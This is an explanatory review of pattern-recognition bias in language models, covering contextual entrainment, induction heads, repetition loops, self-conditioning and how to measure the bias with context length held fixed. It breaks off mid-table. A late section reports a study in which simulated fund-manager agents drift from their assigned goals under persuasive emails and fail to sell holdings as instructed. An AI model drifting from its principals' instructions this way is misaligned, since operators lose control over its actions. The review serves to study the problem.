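# Pattern-recognition bias in language models: what has been verified in production and what has not

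## What the bias is and what it would take to verify it

Pattern-recognition bias is the tendency of a language model to continue a pattern because it is frequent in the text the model has just read, even when the task calls for something else. Suppose a company asks an AI system to assess twenty CVs for an accounting job. The first nineteen applicants are much alike and lack the required certificate, and the system rejects each one in the same three sentences. The twentieth applicant has the certificate, but the system rejects them in the same three sentences too. This example is an invented, sharper version of a problem reported by a developer. Ji (2025) writes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the agent product Manus often falls into repeating itself when reviewing a batch of twenty résumés.

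Whether anyone has verified this in production, meaning in systems that do real work for users, depends on what counts as the bias and what counts as verifying it. The CV story doesn't settle either question.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes from them a probability for every token that might come next. The text it reads before it produces an output is its context. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that a model can often do a task when the context includes a few worked examples, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting.

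The CV system is an agent, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as a language model that uses tools in a loop. It opens a CV with one tool and files a verdict with another, and each action and result goes into the context before the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the context, runs the tools and controls how much of the history the model sees. By the twentieth CV, the context holds nineteen reviews that the model wrote. Nobody put them there as examples, but they have the same form, a CV followed by an answer, and a model that is good at picking up tasks from examples may infer that its task is to reject CVs.

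### A definition with length held fixed

One wrong verdict after nineteen similar ones proves little, since the agent might have missed the certificate on a CV that came first. The error is a case of the bias only if the nineteen reviews made it more likely. That is a claim about cause, and it compares two contexts:

B(n, m; L) = P(continue | n matching examples, length L) − P(continue | m matching examples, length L), with m smaller than n

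P(continue) is the probability that the model's next output follows the pattern on an item where the task calls for something else. L is the length of the context in tokens. The experimenter sets n and m and keeps the instructions and the final item fixed. If B is above zero, the extra matching examples made the model more likely to follow the pattern.

Length (L) is easy to overlook. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent rejects the twentieth applicant in 10% of runs when it sees that CV alone, and in 40% of runs when it sees it after the nineteen reviews. Some of that 30-point increase may be due to length, because the reviews add thousands of tokens to the context, and models get worse at finding details in long contexts whatever those contexts contain. To check, the experimenter replaces the reviews with unrelated documents of the same total length. If the agent now rejects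 the applicant in 30% of runs, length accounts for 20 of the 30 points and the pattern for the other 10. An engineer who varied the wording of the reviews would be addressing only those 10 points.

Published experiments do not always separate the effect of an action's frequency from the effect of context length. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models choose among ten buttons with different payoffs. They took a short history of random choices and repeated its last action up to 100 times. Google's Gemma2 model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, although the history contained a better one. Each repetition also lengthened the context, so it is unclear how much of the 96% comes from each effect. The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time on histories built the same way. This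 shows that longer contexts do not make every model repeat the most frequent action, but it does not separate the two effects in the smaller model.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the definition. Models kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, making a chosen share of them wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which long context explains. It fell further when the history contained more errors, and because the turn and format were the same, only the content can account for that further drop. The "pattern" in this experiment is being wrong, which is looser than nineteen identical verdicts. The researchers also found that models that reason before answering do not show the effect, so a value of B applies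 to a model in a particular setting and does not carry over to the same model with reasoning switched on.

Choosing what to put in place of the removed examples is a separate problem. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, number the records in a ledger, and inserted extra text before every step. A list of codes that the model had already seen broke the numbering much earlier than a longer block of irrelevant prose did, and Serval at first concluded that the content caused the failures. A further experiment used a block with the same layout and almost exactly the same length as the list, but with codes that never occurred in the ledger. The numbering failed in 19 of 20 runs with each block. Serval withdrew the conclusion, though the comparison was too noisy to show that the two blocks are equivalent. This suggests that, for the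 CVs, nineteen reviews with the same layout and length but varying verdicts would be a better control than unrelated documents.

### What it is easily confused with

A model may favour an answer because that answer was common in its training data. If rejections far outnumbered invitations in that data, the model may favour rejection on the first CV. This preference appears in both terms of the formula, so it largely cancels. Schmied and colleagues describe a further control, reshuffling the action labels at every step, so that a preference for the word "blue" over "magenta" is not mistaken for a preference for the frequent action.

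The confusion is harder to rule out in the closest published analogue to the twentieth CV. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, took webpages with groups of matching elements, changed the width or font size of one element, and asked five leading commercial models to fill in the missing value from a screenshot and the page's code. On average, the models gave the neighbours' value, 100%, in 70% of the width cases and 80% of the font cases. The paper's bias rate is the share of answers equal to the repeated value. This is a single P(continue) with no second term to subtract, because the study did not vary the number of repeats. 100% is also a common width in web code. Some of the models' written reasoning does suggest that they followed the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, estimated one card at about 118% and then answered 100% to match the other cards.

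An effect of position can also look like an effect of frequency. When models chose among several answers in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Claude Opus strongly preferred the last one and Llama 3 8B the first, and such preferences grew with the length of the context. The CV agent wrote its nineteenth rejection just before it reached the twentieth applicant. If it copies only that rejection, a single rejection in the same position would have the same effect as nineteen. An experimenter can test this by keeping the last review identical in both contexts and varying only the earlier ones.

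Models recall information less accurately as their context grows, a general decline that Anthropic calls context rot. On its own, this decline should produce scattered errors, both wrong invitations and wrong rejections, whereas the bias pushes errors towards the pattern. The two can also combine, because an agent that has lost track of the certificate has little to rely on except the earlier verdicts. They tend to grow at the same time, too. Serval notes this overlap for the duplicate-recognition errors that accumulated late in the 400-step runs, where the design could not separate the effects of elapsed time, context length and the number of stored items.

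The bias is hard to distinguish from useful learning from examples, because the mechanism may be the same. Anthropic still strongly advises developers to give models diverse examples, and an agent that keeps the layout and criteria of its first nineteen reviews is doing what the company wants. Following the pattern is right when the earlier items are good evidence about how to treat the next one and neither the instructions nor the item itself contradicts them. Sometimes it is also right to repeat the earlier answer. When the odd card on a webpage was 80% as wide as its neighbours, the models in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave the neighbours' value in 51% of cases; when it was 110% as wide, they gave it in 82%. If an element looks almost the same as its neighbours, their value is a reasonable guess. Repeating the earlier answer is not reasonable for the CV agent if page two is legible.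 A test of the bias therefore needs items whose right answer is clear and differs from the pattern.

### What researchers call it

"Pattern-recognition bias" is a descriptive label. It does not appear to have an established definition in the research literature, where people who study the tendency, or something close to it, use other names:

- Pattern match suppression: a task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that instructs a model to break a repeated pattern, on which every model did poorly.
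- Content continuation bias: in *OffsetBias* (2024), the preference of models that grade answers for a response that carries on the input text over one that follows the instruction.
- Frequency bias: Schmied and colleagues' term for choosing the most frequent action in the context even when it pays badly.
- Self-conditioning: Sinha and colleagues' term for making more errors after seeing one's own earlier errors.
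- Pattern-completion bias: Nguyen and colleagues' term for restoring the repeated value where one element deviates.
- Conversational inertia: an agent's imitation of its own earlier responses as though they were examples, as Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, describe it.
- Contextual entrainment: the rise in a token's probability after it has appeared in the context, relevant or not.
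- Goal drift: an agent's departure over time from the goal it was given.

These terms mean different things. Goal drift is an outcome that many causes could produce, and contextual entrainment is a change in probabilities that may never alter an output. Even a modest name can be an overstatement. In one of Serval's experiments, the model's history contained a planted record number that was too high by ten, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. Serval had chosen the label "pattern continuation supported" for this result in advance, but then warned that it was an over-interpretation. The model may have treated the previous value as authoritative or applied a rule of "previous plus one", and its task was in any case to carry the number forward.

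### Three claims in "verified in production"

At its weakest, "verified in production" can mean that matching examples in the context changed what the model did in some system doing real work. Even this needs a comparison, because a repeated verdict looks the same in a log whether or not the matching examples caused it.

A known rate is a stronger claim, because it gives the share of real outputs that the bias altered. That share depends on B and on how often following the pattern gives a different answer from doing the task. If one CV in 200 breaks the pattern and B is 30 points, the bias alters about three reviews in 2,000. A benchmark can provide an estimate of B, but the frequency of exceptions has to be measured in real traffic. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, kept 30 of 484 real webpages and then added the exceptions themselves, so their 70% doesn't measure how often a developer's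 page contains one.

Someone may also mean that the bias causes a known share of failures, which would not have happened without the pattern in the context. This share depends on how often the agent fails for other reasons as well as on how often the bias causes a failure. A bias that rarely causes failures can still account for a large share of them if the agent seldom fails for any other reason.

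Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims. The table ranks them by what they can support about production, weakest first.

| Kind of evidence | The effect occurs there | It has a known rate | It causes a known share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on single prompts | Only that it could | No | No |
| Simulated agents | Only that it could, under closer conditions | No | No |
| Operators' own reports | Weakly | No | No |
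| Logs of deployed systems | Suggestively | Of repetition, not of bias | No |
| Replays of recorded production sessions | Yes | Yes, if the sessions are a random sample | In part |

Laboratory experiments offer the best control over n and L, but they rank as the weakest evidence here because the systems they test have no users. Operators' reports come from production, but they usually rest on someone noticing a run of similar outputs, with nothing to compare them to. Logs add numbers but still lack a controlled comparison, because nobody set n. An agent that has just handled nineteen similar CVs is also deep into a long session, probably for the kind of customer who sends CVs in bulk, and any of these three factors could make its errors more frequent.

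A replay test restores the comparison. The experimenter takes the context of a real session just before the twentieth review, makes a second copy of equal length with varied verdicts, and runs the same model in the same harness many times on each. The difference between the two rejection rates is B for that session. The replay does not cover the rest of the task, and a wrong verdict may matter only days later, when somebody reads the shortlist. To measure the share of failures, the operator would have to continue replays of failed sessions to the end of the task, or run a live trial in which the harness randomly assigns sessions to uniform or varied histories and someone counts the failures in each group.

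## Experiments on single prompts

In the simplest laboratory test of the bias, an experimenter gives a model one piece of text and records the probability of each possible next token. The experimenter writes the whole context, so two prompts can differ in exactly one respect. Measuring probabilities also makes it possible to detect effects that are not visible in the output, because a token can become a hundred times more likely and still never appear in what the model writes.

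### How a model copies from its context

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. At each position, an attention head scores the earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

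Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) described the best-known copying mechanism, the induction head, in small transformers. If the context contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head predicts B. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies each token's identity into the next position, so B's position holds a record of A. When A reappears, the second head, in a later layer, attends to the position with that record and raises B's logit. The mechanism works on random tokens, so it does not depend on phrases memorised in training. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) later identified induction heads in full-sized models such as Llama-3-8B.

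In the CV agent's context, "Decision:" might have come before "reject" nineteen times. A twentieth "Decision:" is the kind of trigger an induction head responds to.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named contextual entrainment, a looser effect that needs no trigger, only an earlier appearance of the token. Their prompts came from a dataset of simple facts. A query might be "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the researchers put one of four contexts in front of it:

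- Related: a true fact of the same kind, such as that bananas are white on the inside.
- Irrelevant: a true fact of another kind, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa.
- Random: a single random token, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: a false fact of the same kind, such as that bananas are green on the inside.

They then compared the probability of the context's token ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") with and without the context, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Without the context, the probability was typically between 0.00001 and 0.001. With it, the probability was up to 10 to 100 times higher. The increase was statistically significant in every model, including one that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The random token is the most informative case because "Promotion" has nothing to do with mangoes and makes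 the prompt only one token longer, so neither meaning nor length plausibly explains the increase.

A hundredfold increase in a token's probability usually starts from a value near zero. If a token rises from 0.01% to 1% and the right answer has 90%, a system that always takes the most probable token will still give the right answer. Niu and colleagues' results for country capitals fit this. When the context was added, the distracting city moved on average from about 1,757th to about 38th in the model's ranking of next tokens, while the correct capital stayed first.

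Small probabilities matter more when a system samples many tokens at random. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of producing the wrong token, the chance of at least one wrong token is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.01% per step, it is 1%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally prone to the error, which is rarely true. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling. A filter that drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability would remove a 1% token whenever the right answer has 90%.

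Besides leading the model to copy, context can make clear what kind of answer is expected. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football", but after a distracting sentence about Russian in Russia, it favoured "Spanish". Meaning also affects the strength of entrainment, since counterfactual contexts boosted their token more than true ones did. Induction heads, by contrast, copy largely regardless of meaning.

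To locate the effect, the researchers attached a switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to favour the correct token over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For country capitals, this turned off 36 heads, or 3.5%, and lowered the distracting city's average rank from 38 to about 1,290, most of the way back to its rank without any context. Across 15 kinds of fact, the share of heads turned off ranged from 2.9% to 10.7%.

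Switching off the 36 heads barely affected the model's ability to learn from examples. When the prompt contained one, two or five examples of spelling correction or translation, accuracy fell by no more than 3 points. This suggests that a model can lose much of its attraction to stray tokens and still learn from examples. The evidence is limited, though, because a stray token is a much weaker pattern than nineteen identical reviews.

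### From tokens to sentences

An agent that follows a pattern repeats whole verdicts and commands. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) therefore measured whole sentences in 26 open models from seven families. They took the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens after a prompt that contained the sentence and subtracted the average after a prompt that didn't. On survey questions about social values, the gain was 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 3.35 for the one with 32 billion. If these are natural logarithms, each token of the sentence became, on average, about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and about 28 times as probable in the larger one.

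Some of that gain could come from the topic, since one sentence about family values makes others more likely. Liu and Chu measured this effect with a statement that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question. It gained roughly 0.4 to 1.0, a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 per token, so most of the original gain comes from the sentence itself appearing in the prompt.

The gain for the copied sentence mostly shrank as models got larger, while the gain for related sentences grew. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), which covers two older model families of up to 13 billion parameters, entrainment fell with model size when the context was on the same subject as the query, but rose when the context was irrelevant or random.

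Liu and Chu also let six models answer factual questions freely. One true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The instruction-tuned version lost only 6.2 points. Among other instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B lost 6.6 points and Mistral-7B gained 0.6. The results for instruction-tuned models are more relevant to production, because products normally use models tuned to follow instructions.

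False sentences hurt five of the six models more, but they test something different here than in Niu and colleagues' study. Liu and Chu's false sentence directly addresses the question, for instance by stating that Tokyo is part of France. A model that answers "France" may be treating the prompt as a source of information, which is often what its user wants.

Another result suggests that these accuracy figures reflect more than copying. When the researchers put instruction-tuned Gemma's own earlier answer in the context, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, whereas copying that answer would have left accuracy unchanged.

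In the survey questions, the context varied in content but hardly in length. Each question followed a statement supporting or opposing a view on a different question. Models that normally took the supporting side kept to it in 82.1% of cases after a supporting statement and in 73.4% after an opposing one. Models that normally took the opposing side kept to it in 63.6% of cases after an opposing statement and in 54.9% after a supporting one. Both gaps are 8.7 points, and since all the contexts are short statements of the same type, their content is the likely cause. The evidence is thin because the contexts came from only five survey items and an automatic similarity score determined which side each answer took.

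### Do different tasks use the same heads?

Niu and colleagues' search selected a different set of heads for each kind of fact, and they concluded that the heads are specific to the task. If that is right, anyone who wants to suppress copying inside a model needs a separate search for every task, rather than one change to a shared set of heads that could help with many tasks.

Liu and Chu looked for heads shared across different kinds of fact by running the search on 16 kinds and keeping the heads selected in at least half of the searches. These made up 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching them off cut average sentence-level entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, whereas switching off random sets of the same size left it at 2.01. Switching off the heads selected for each particular kind of fact cut it to 0.05.

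Accuracy recovered only slightly. Across the six models, an irrelevant sentence had lowered it from 77.5% to 60.7%. Turning off the shared heads raised it to 64.5%, and turning off the task's own heads raised it to only 62.1%, although entrainment almost disappeared. Turning off the task's own heads also lowers accuracy by 6.8 points when there is no distracting sentence, which may hide some of the benefit. Even so, entrainment does not seem to be the main reason for the lost accuracy.

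In October 2026, Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the question of shared heads more directly. Their prompts put a true parallel fact before the query, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They covered 19 kinds of relation, grouped into four families, and used Llama-3.1-8B for the main experiments. For each prompt they calculated a margin M, the correct answer's logit minus the distractor's, and then the share of the lost margin that switching off a set of heads restores:

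R = (M with the distractor and the heads off − M with the distractor) / (M without the distractor − M with the distractor)

R = 1 means full recovery. A set of 80 heads found by searching on all the relations together reached an average R of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for sets found by searching only on the relation being tested. Both values exceed 1, so switching these heads off does more than undo the distraction. The single-relation sets shared about 33 of their 80 heads with the general set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

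Heads found by searching on one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family and worst on the rest. Zheng and Shi conclude that the searches find a shared core and some relation-sensitive parts. Niu and colleagues had already noticed some overlap between their sets, so the new result refines their claim more than it overturns it. The new result applies only to prompts where the distractor did measurable harm, because Zheng and Shi kept the 1,722 of 2,280 test cases in which the model initially favoured the right answer and then lost at least 0.5 of its margin.

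The dispute has little practical effect for most operators at present, because a company that uses a model through a commercial interface can't switch off the model's attention heads.

### From one appearance to many

The entrainment experiments compare a token or sentence that appeared once with one that did not appear (n = 1 and m = 0 in the notation for B). The CV agent's problem depends on how much a second or a nineteenth appearance adds, which these experiments mostly don't test.

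Attention gives a reason to expect the number of appearances to matter. Suppose that a head gives each matching position 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, and that the context has 1,000 ordinary positions (the numbers are invented). With n matches, the share of attention that goes to them is

100n / (100n + 1,000)

In this simplified case, this share is 9% for one match, 33% for five and 66% for nineteen, so more matches strengthen the pattern, but later ones add less than early ones. Length weakens the pattern, since doubling the number of ordinary positions lowers the share for nineteen matches to 49%.

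Experiments on repeated text show that early repetitions add the most. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence in the context and measured how likely the model was to write it again. The probability rose with every repetition, which they called a self-reinforcement effect. Sentences that were probable from the start, such as those from books and Wikipedia, came close to the maximum probability after a few repetitions. As a result, a model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck in a loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) offers this as an explanation for repetition in a financial code system.

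Newer models behave similarly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports tests with up to 200 repetitions of a sentence on open models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The log-odds of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 (about 400 to 1) to 18 (about 66 million to 1). Half of the sentences locked after between 5 and 71 repetitions, meaning that the filters that remove improbable tokens left the model no alternative at any point in the sentence.

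The study also tested common remedies. A presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, left at least 77% of the loops locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty over the whole context, which grows with each appearance, left none locked. This result would be expected if the model's tendency to repeat the text keeps growing, because a fixed penalty eventually becomes too small.

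Speech models show a similar effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. In both models tested, more insertions led to more repeats.

None of these repetition experiments shows the bias as defined here, because no task calls for anything other than repetition. If a text repeats one sentence two hundred times, the best guess is that the same sentence comes next. The CV agent's context is also far less uniform than these texts, since a new CV separates each verdict from the next. A model shows the bias only if it continues a pattern despite an instruction or a clear fact to the contrary, as models did in the *Inverse Scaling* task where the instruction was to break a pattern.

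### Frequency as evidence

Following a frequent pattern can also be sound inference, as in an experiment with coin flips. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*) gave models of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation a list of flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They told the models that the flips might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm. When the list was short, the models continued it with sequences that looked random. As the list grew, GPT-3.5 switched sharply to repeating the pattern.

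The researchers explain the switch as a choice between hypotheses. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of one half, while a rule that generates the pattern gives it a probability of one. Each flip that fits the pattern therefore doubles the odds in favour of the rule. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the rule (an invented figure), ten flips bring them to about even and twenty to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A model that acts only on the more likely hypothesis will change abruptly around the tenth flip, while one that averages over both will change more gradually.

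On this account, the CV agent's nineteen rejections of applicants without the certificate shouldn't change the odds between "reject everyone" and "reject everyone without the certificate", because both rules predict them equally well. If the agent still becomes more likely to reject the twentieth applicant, it is not simply weighing the evidence correctly. It may be copying, or favouring the simpler rule. This is why a test needs matching examples that are not themselves evidence against the right answer.

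The same study contains a case closer to pattern-recognition bias. When Bigelow and colleagues asked two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for flips of a coin weighted towards tails, most of the sequences ended in repeated "Tails", which the prompt had not requested. GPT-4 stayed close to the requested proportion. The experiment did not replace the earlier tails with anything else, so it does not show that they caused the later ones.

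Few-shot classification offers a cleaner test. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled reviews and asked it to label a new one as positive or negative. The model leaned towards whichever label was more common in the examples, which they called majority-label bias. They changed the mix of labels but kept the number of examples the same, so the length of the context hardly varied. The model also favoured labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. GPT-3 is an early model, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in models tuned to follow instructions.

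Later models can read many more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reported that putting hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt could override preferences a model had acquired in training. This is useful when the examples are right, but a long enough run of bad examples might also override good habits. A company's agent would seldom produce such a run by accident.

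Further repetitions of a claim eventually make little difference, however, according to the analysis in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), because the model's internal state settles as they accumulate. The paper examines prompts that assert the same claim many times, much as a search system might retrieve several documents that repeat it. Depending on the model and the question, the answer may have changed by the time the state settles, or it may never change. The number of documents supporting a claim is therefore not enough to predict a model's answer.

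### Which experiments hold length fixed

To measure B, an experiment needs a fixed length and a right answer that differs from the pattern. Most of the single-prompt studies don't meet both conditions.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What happened to length | Right answer that differs from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Whether a token appeared | Grew by one token or one sentence | Yes |
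| Liu and Chu, survey questions | Which side a statement took | About the same | No, because the answers are opinions |
| Xu and colleagues | Number of copies of a sentence | Copies add text | No |
| *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* | Number of copies of a sentence | Copies add text | No |
| Bigelow and colleagues, repeated patterns | Number of flips that fit a pattern | Grew with the number | No |
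| Zhao and colleagues | Share of examples with each label | About the same | Yes, for reviews with the minority label |

The added length confounds some of these results less than others. Context rot would not make one particular sentence almost certain, so the repetition itself must account for most of the increase in that sentence's probability. The coin-flip lists contain at most 100 flips, so the decline that models show over many thousands of tokens is unlikely to explain the switch.

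The size of the effect is harder to establish. In the repetition experiments, each added copy also puts the text directly before the model's output and moves the original further from it. Some of the increase may come from the most recent copy alone, as it might with the CV agent's nineteenth rejection.

Of the six experiments, Zhao and colleagues' is the closest to B, but it used a few short reviews and a model from 2020. Sinha and colleagues applied a similar idea to newer models and much longer histories, using running sums and varying the share of wrong answers at a fixed turn.

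### Patterns in very long contexts

Because later examples add less and length can weaken a pattern, results from short prompts are a poor guide to how an agent behaves with hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of its twelve tasks require learning a pattern from many observations, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. More observations should make these tasks easier.

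For some models they did, up to a moderate length, after which performance declined. Newer commercial models also had difficulty. Yen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 512,000 tokens. Many of their results on the pattern tasks were barely better than a simple guessing strategy, although the models scored close to the maximum on tasks that only required finding a fact in the text.

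This does not mean that long contexts protect a model from pattern-recognition bias. A model may well lose track of a subtle pattern, such as a chess player's style, and still copy an obvious one, such as nineteen identical verdicts. LEAPS also rewards a model for following the pattern, so a low score shows a failure to learn from the context and does not directly measure whether the model follows it too closely. The number of observations grows with the length of the context, so the benchmark does not separate their effects.

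The researchers found models assuming patterns that were not there. They describe one case in detail, from a task based on a competition to forecast market movements. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, noted that the answer in two of the examples was the same as the last number in the input. It took this as the rule, ignored the other examples and gave the wrong answer. The paper does not report how often such errors occur.

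The mistake resembles the CV agent's, but its cause is nearly the opposite. The model relied on a coincidence in two examples when its context contained many more, so the pattern's frequency cannot explain the error. The model also adopted the false rule while reasoning, so reasoning does not always protect against false patterns, even though Sinha and colleagues found that it removed the effect of earlier errors in their running sums.

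## Experiments on agents in simulated tasks

An agent's actions go into its context, so a weak tendency to follow patterns could grow stronger over a session. Experiments on single prompts can't show this. In a simulated task, researchers can let an agent build up a history, replace that history with a different one, and score what the agent does next.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a very simple running-sum task. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. Among the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested first, all but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

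Self-conditioning is the drop in accuracy after planted errors. The drop does not come only from carrying those errors forward, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total is wrong.

With a fully correct history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100, so greater size had largely solved the problem of long contexts. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

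Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error in a session, because the history contains no errors yet. If one mistake ruins the whole task, as in a long calculation, it therefore does not raise the failure rate. Self-conditioning matters more in work like reviewing CVs, where each item counts separately and one wrong verdict could make another more likely.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not remove the effect. The planted answers did not match the reasoning above them, which might have confused the models. The researchers therefore also generated reasoning that led to the planted answers, but accuracy still fell. When they then deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, which looks like another case of a model copying the form of its earlier turns.

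By contrast, Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason before every answer, kept their accuracy stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have shifted the models from continuing text toward getting the task right. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may approach each turn afresh because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

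### Goal drift in a simulated fund

An agent could keep copying a whole way of working after its instructions tell it to change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* by having models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment fund, Apex Capital. Each step of the simulation is one trading quarter. The agent reads the news and growth forecasts, looks up companies' carbon emissions with a tool, and buys or sells stocks. The fast-growing companies are heavy emitters and the low-emission companies grow slowly, so the agent cannot maximise profits and minimise emissions at once.

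The researchers measured goal drift against a baseline run, in which the same model pursued its goal with an empty portfolio and nobody pressing it to do otherwise. For drift through actions, the score is

D = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the difference is negative

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. If the agent invests 80% of its money in such stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much of the final portfolio consists of stocks that the agent should have sold, again compared with the baseline.

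Arike and colleagues ran each condition with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores. Because negative differences count as zero, chance variation can only push the average up. For example, two runs with differences of +0.1 and −0.1 average 0.05 instead of 0. Very small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one set of runs, the agent had a single goal throughout and received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

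This part of the study mostly measures susceptibility to persuasion. Arike and colleagues suggest that pattern-following may even help here, because an agent that repeats its first, correct purchases keeps pursuing its goal.

Goal switching is the test that resembles the twentieth CV. In the prompt, the researchers gave the agent the goal of minimising emissions, but instructed it to maximise returns first, until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to immediately put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell the heavy emitters. The researchers set the fund to cross this threshold after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps. The longest first phase averaged about 91,000 tokens. They then scored the next ten steps, in which the instructions required a different kind of purchase from the pattern in the history.

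Drift increased with the length of the first phase, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure from emails or articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including those that combined 64 steps with pressure, although it sometimes kept a small part of the holdings it should have sold. Across the models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal, and agents that had drifted more were more likely to describe a mixed or wrong one.

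An agent can fail this test without copying anything. It has to use a tool to find out whether the fund has reached $5 billion. An agent that doesn't check will keep buying heavy emitters because its instructions still appear to require it.

The 20 seeds also provide less variety than 20 separate runs would, because the researchers generated only one first-phase trajectory for each model and ran all 20 tests from it. The tests show how much the agent's behaviour varies after that history, but not how much the result would change with a different one.

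### Is pattern-matching the cause?

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations by changing what the agent saw before the ten scored steps. If distance from the original instructions causes drift, any text of the same length should have a similar effect, so they replaced the whole first phase with a single message that repeated one token to the same length. With the pressure still in place, drift was far lower than after the real first phase, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction. Length alone seems to explain little. The control is imperfect because one long message of repeated tokens is very unlike a multi-turn conversation, and Serval's ledger experiments suggest that layout can matter.

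To test whether pattern-matching causes goal drift, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had done, including its tool calls and their results, with sentences of random strings. This filled the context with examples of an agent answering with nonsense. An agent that copied them would call no tools, buy nothing and receive the maximum drift score. Drift increased with the number of nonsense examples, and they conclude that pattern-matching is the "primary mechanism" behind goal drift.

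That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An agent that diligently buys oil stocks and one that writes gibberish can both score 1, so the same score now represents two different failures. To connect them, the researchers compared how drift increased in the two experiments as the first phase got longer. If the same tendency causes both failures, the scores should rise together.

| Model | Correlation, drift through actions | Correlation, drift through inaction |
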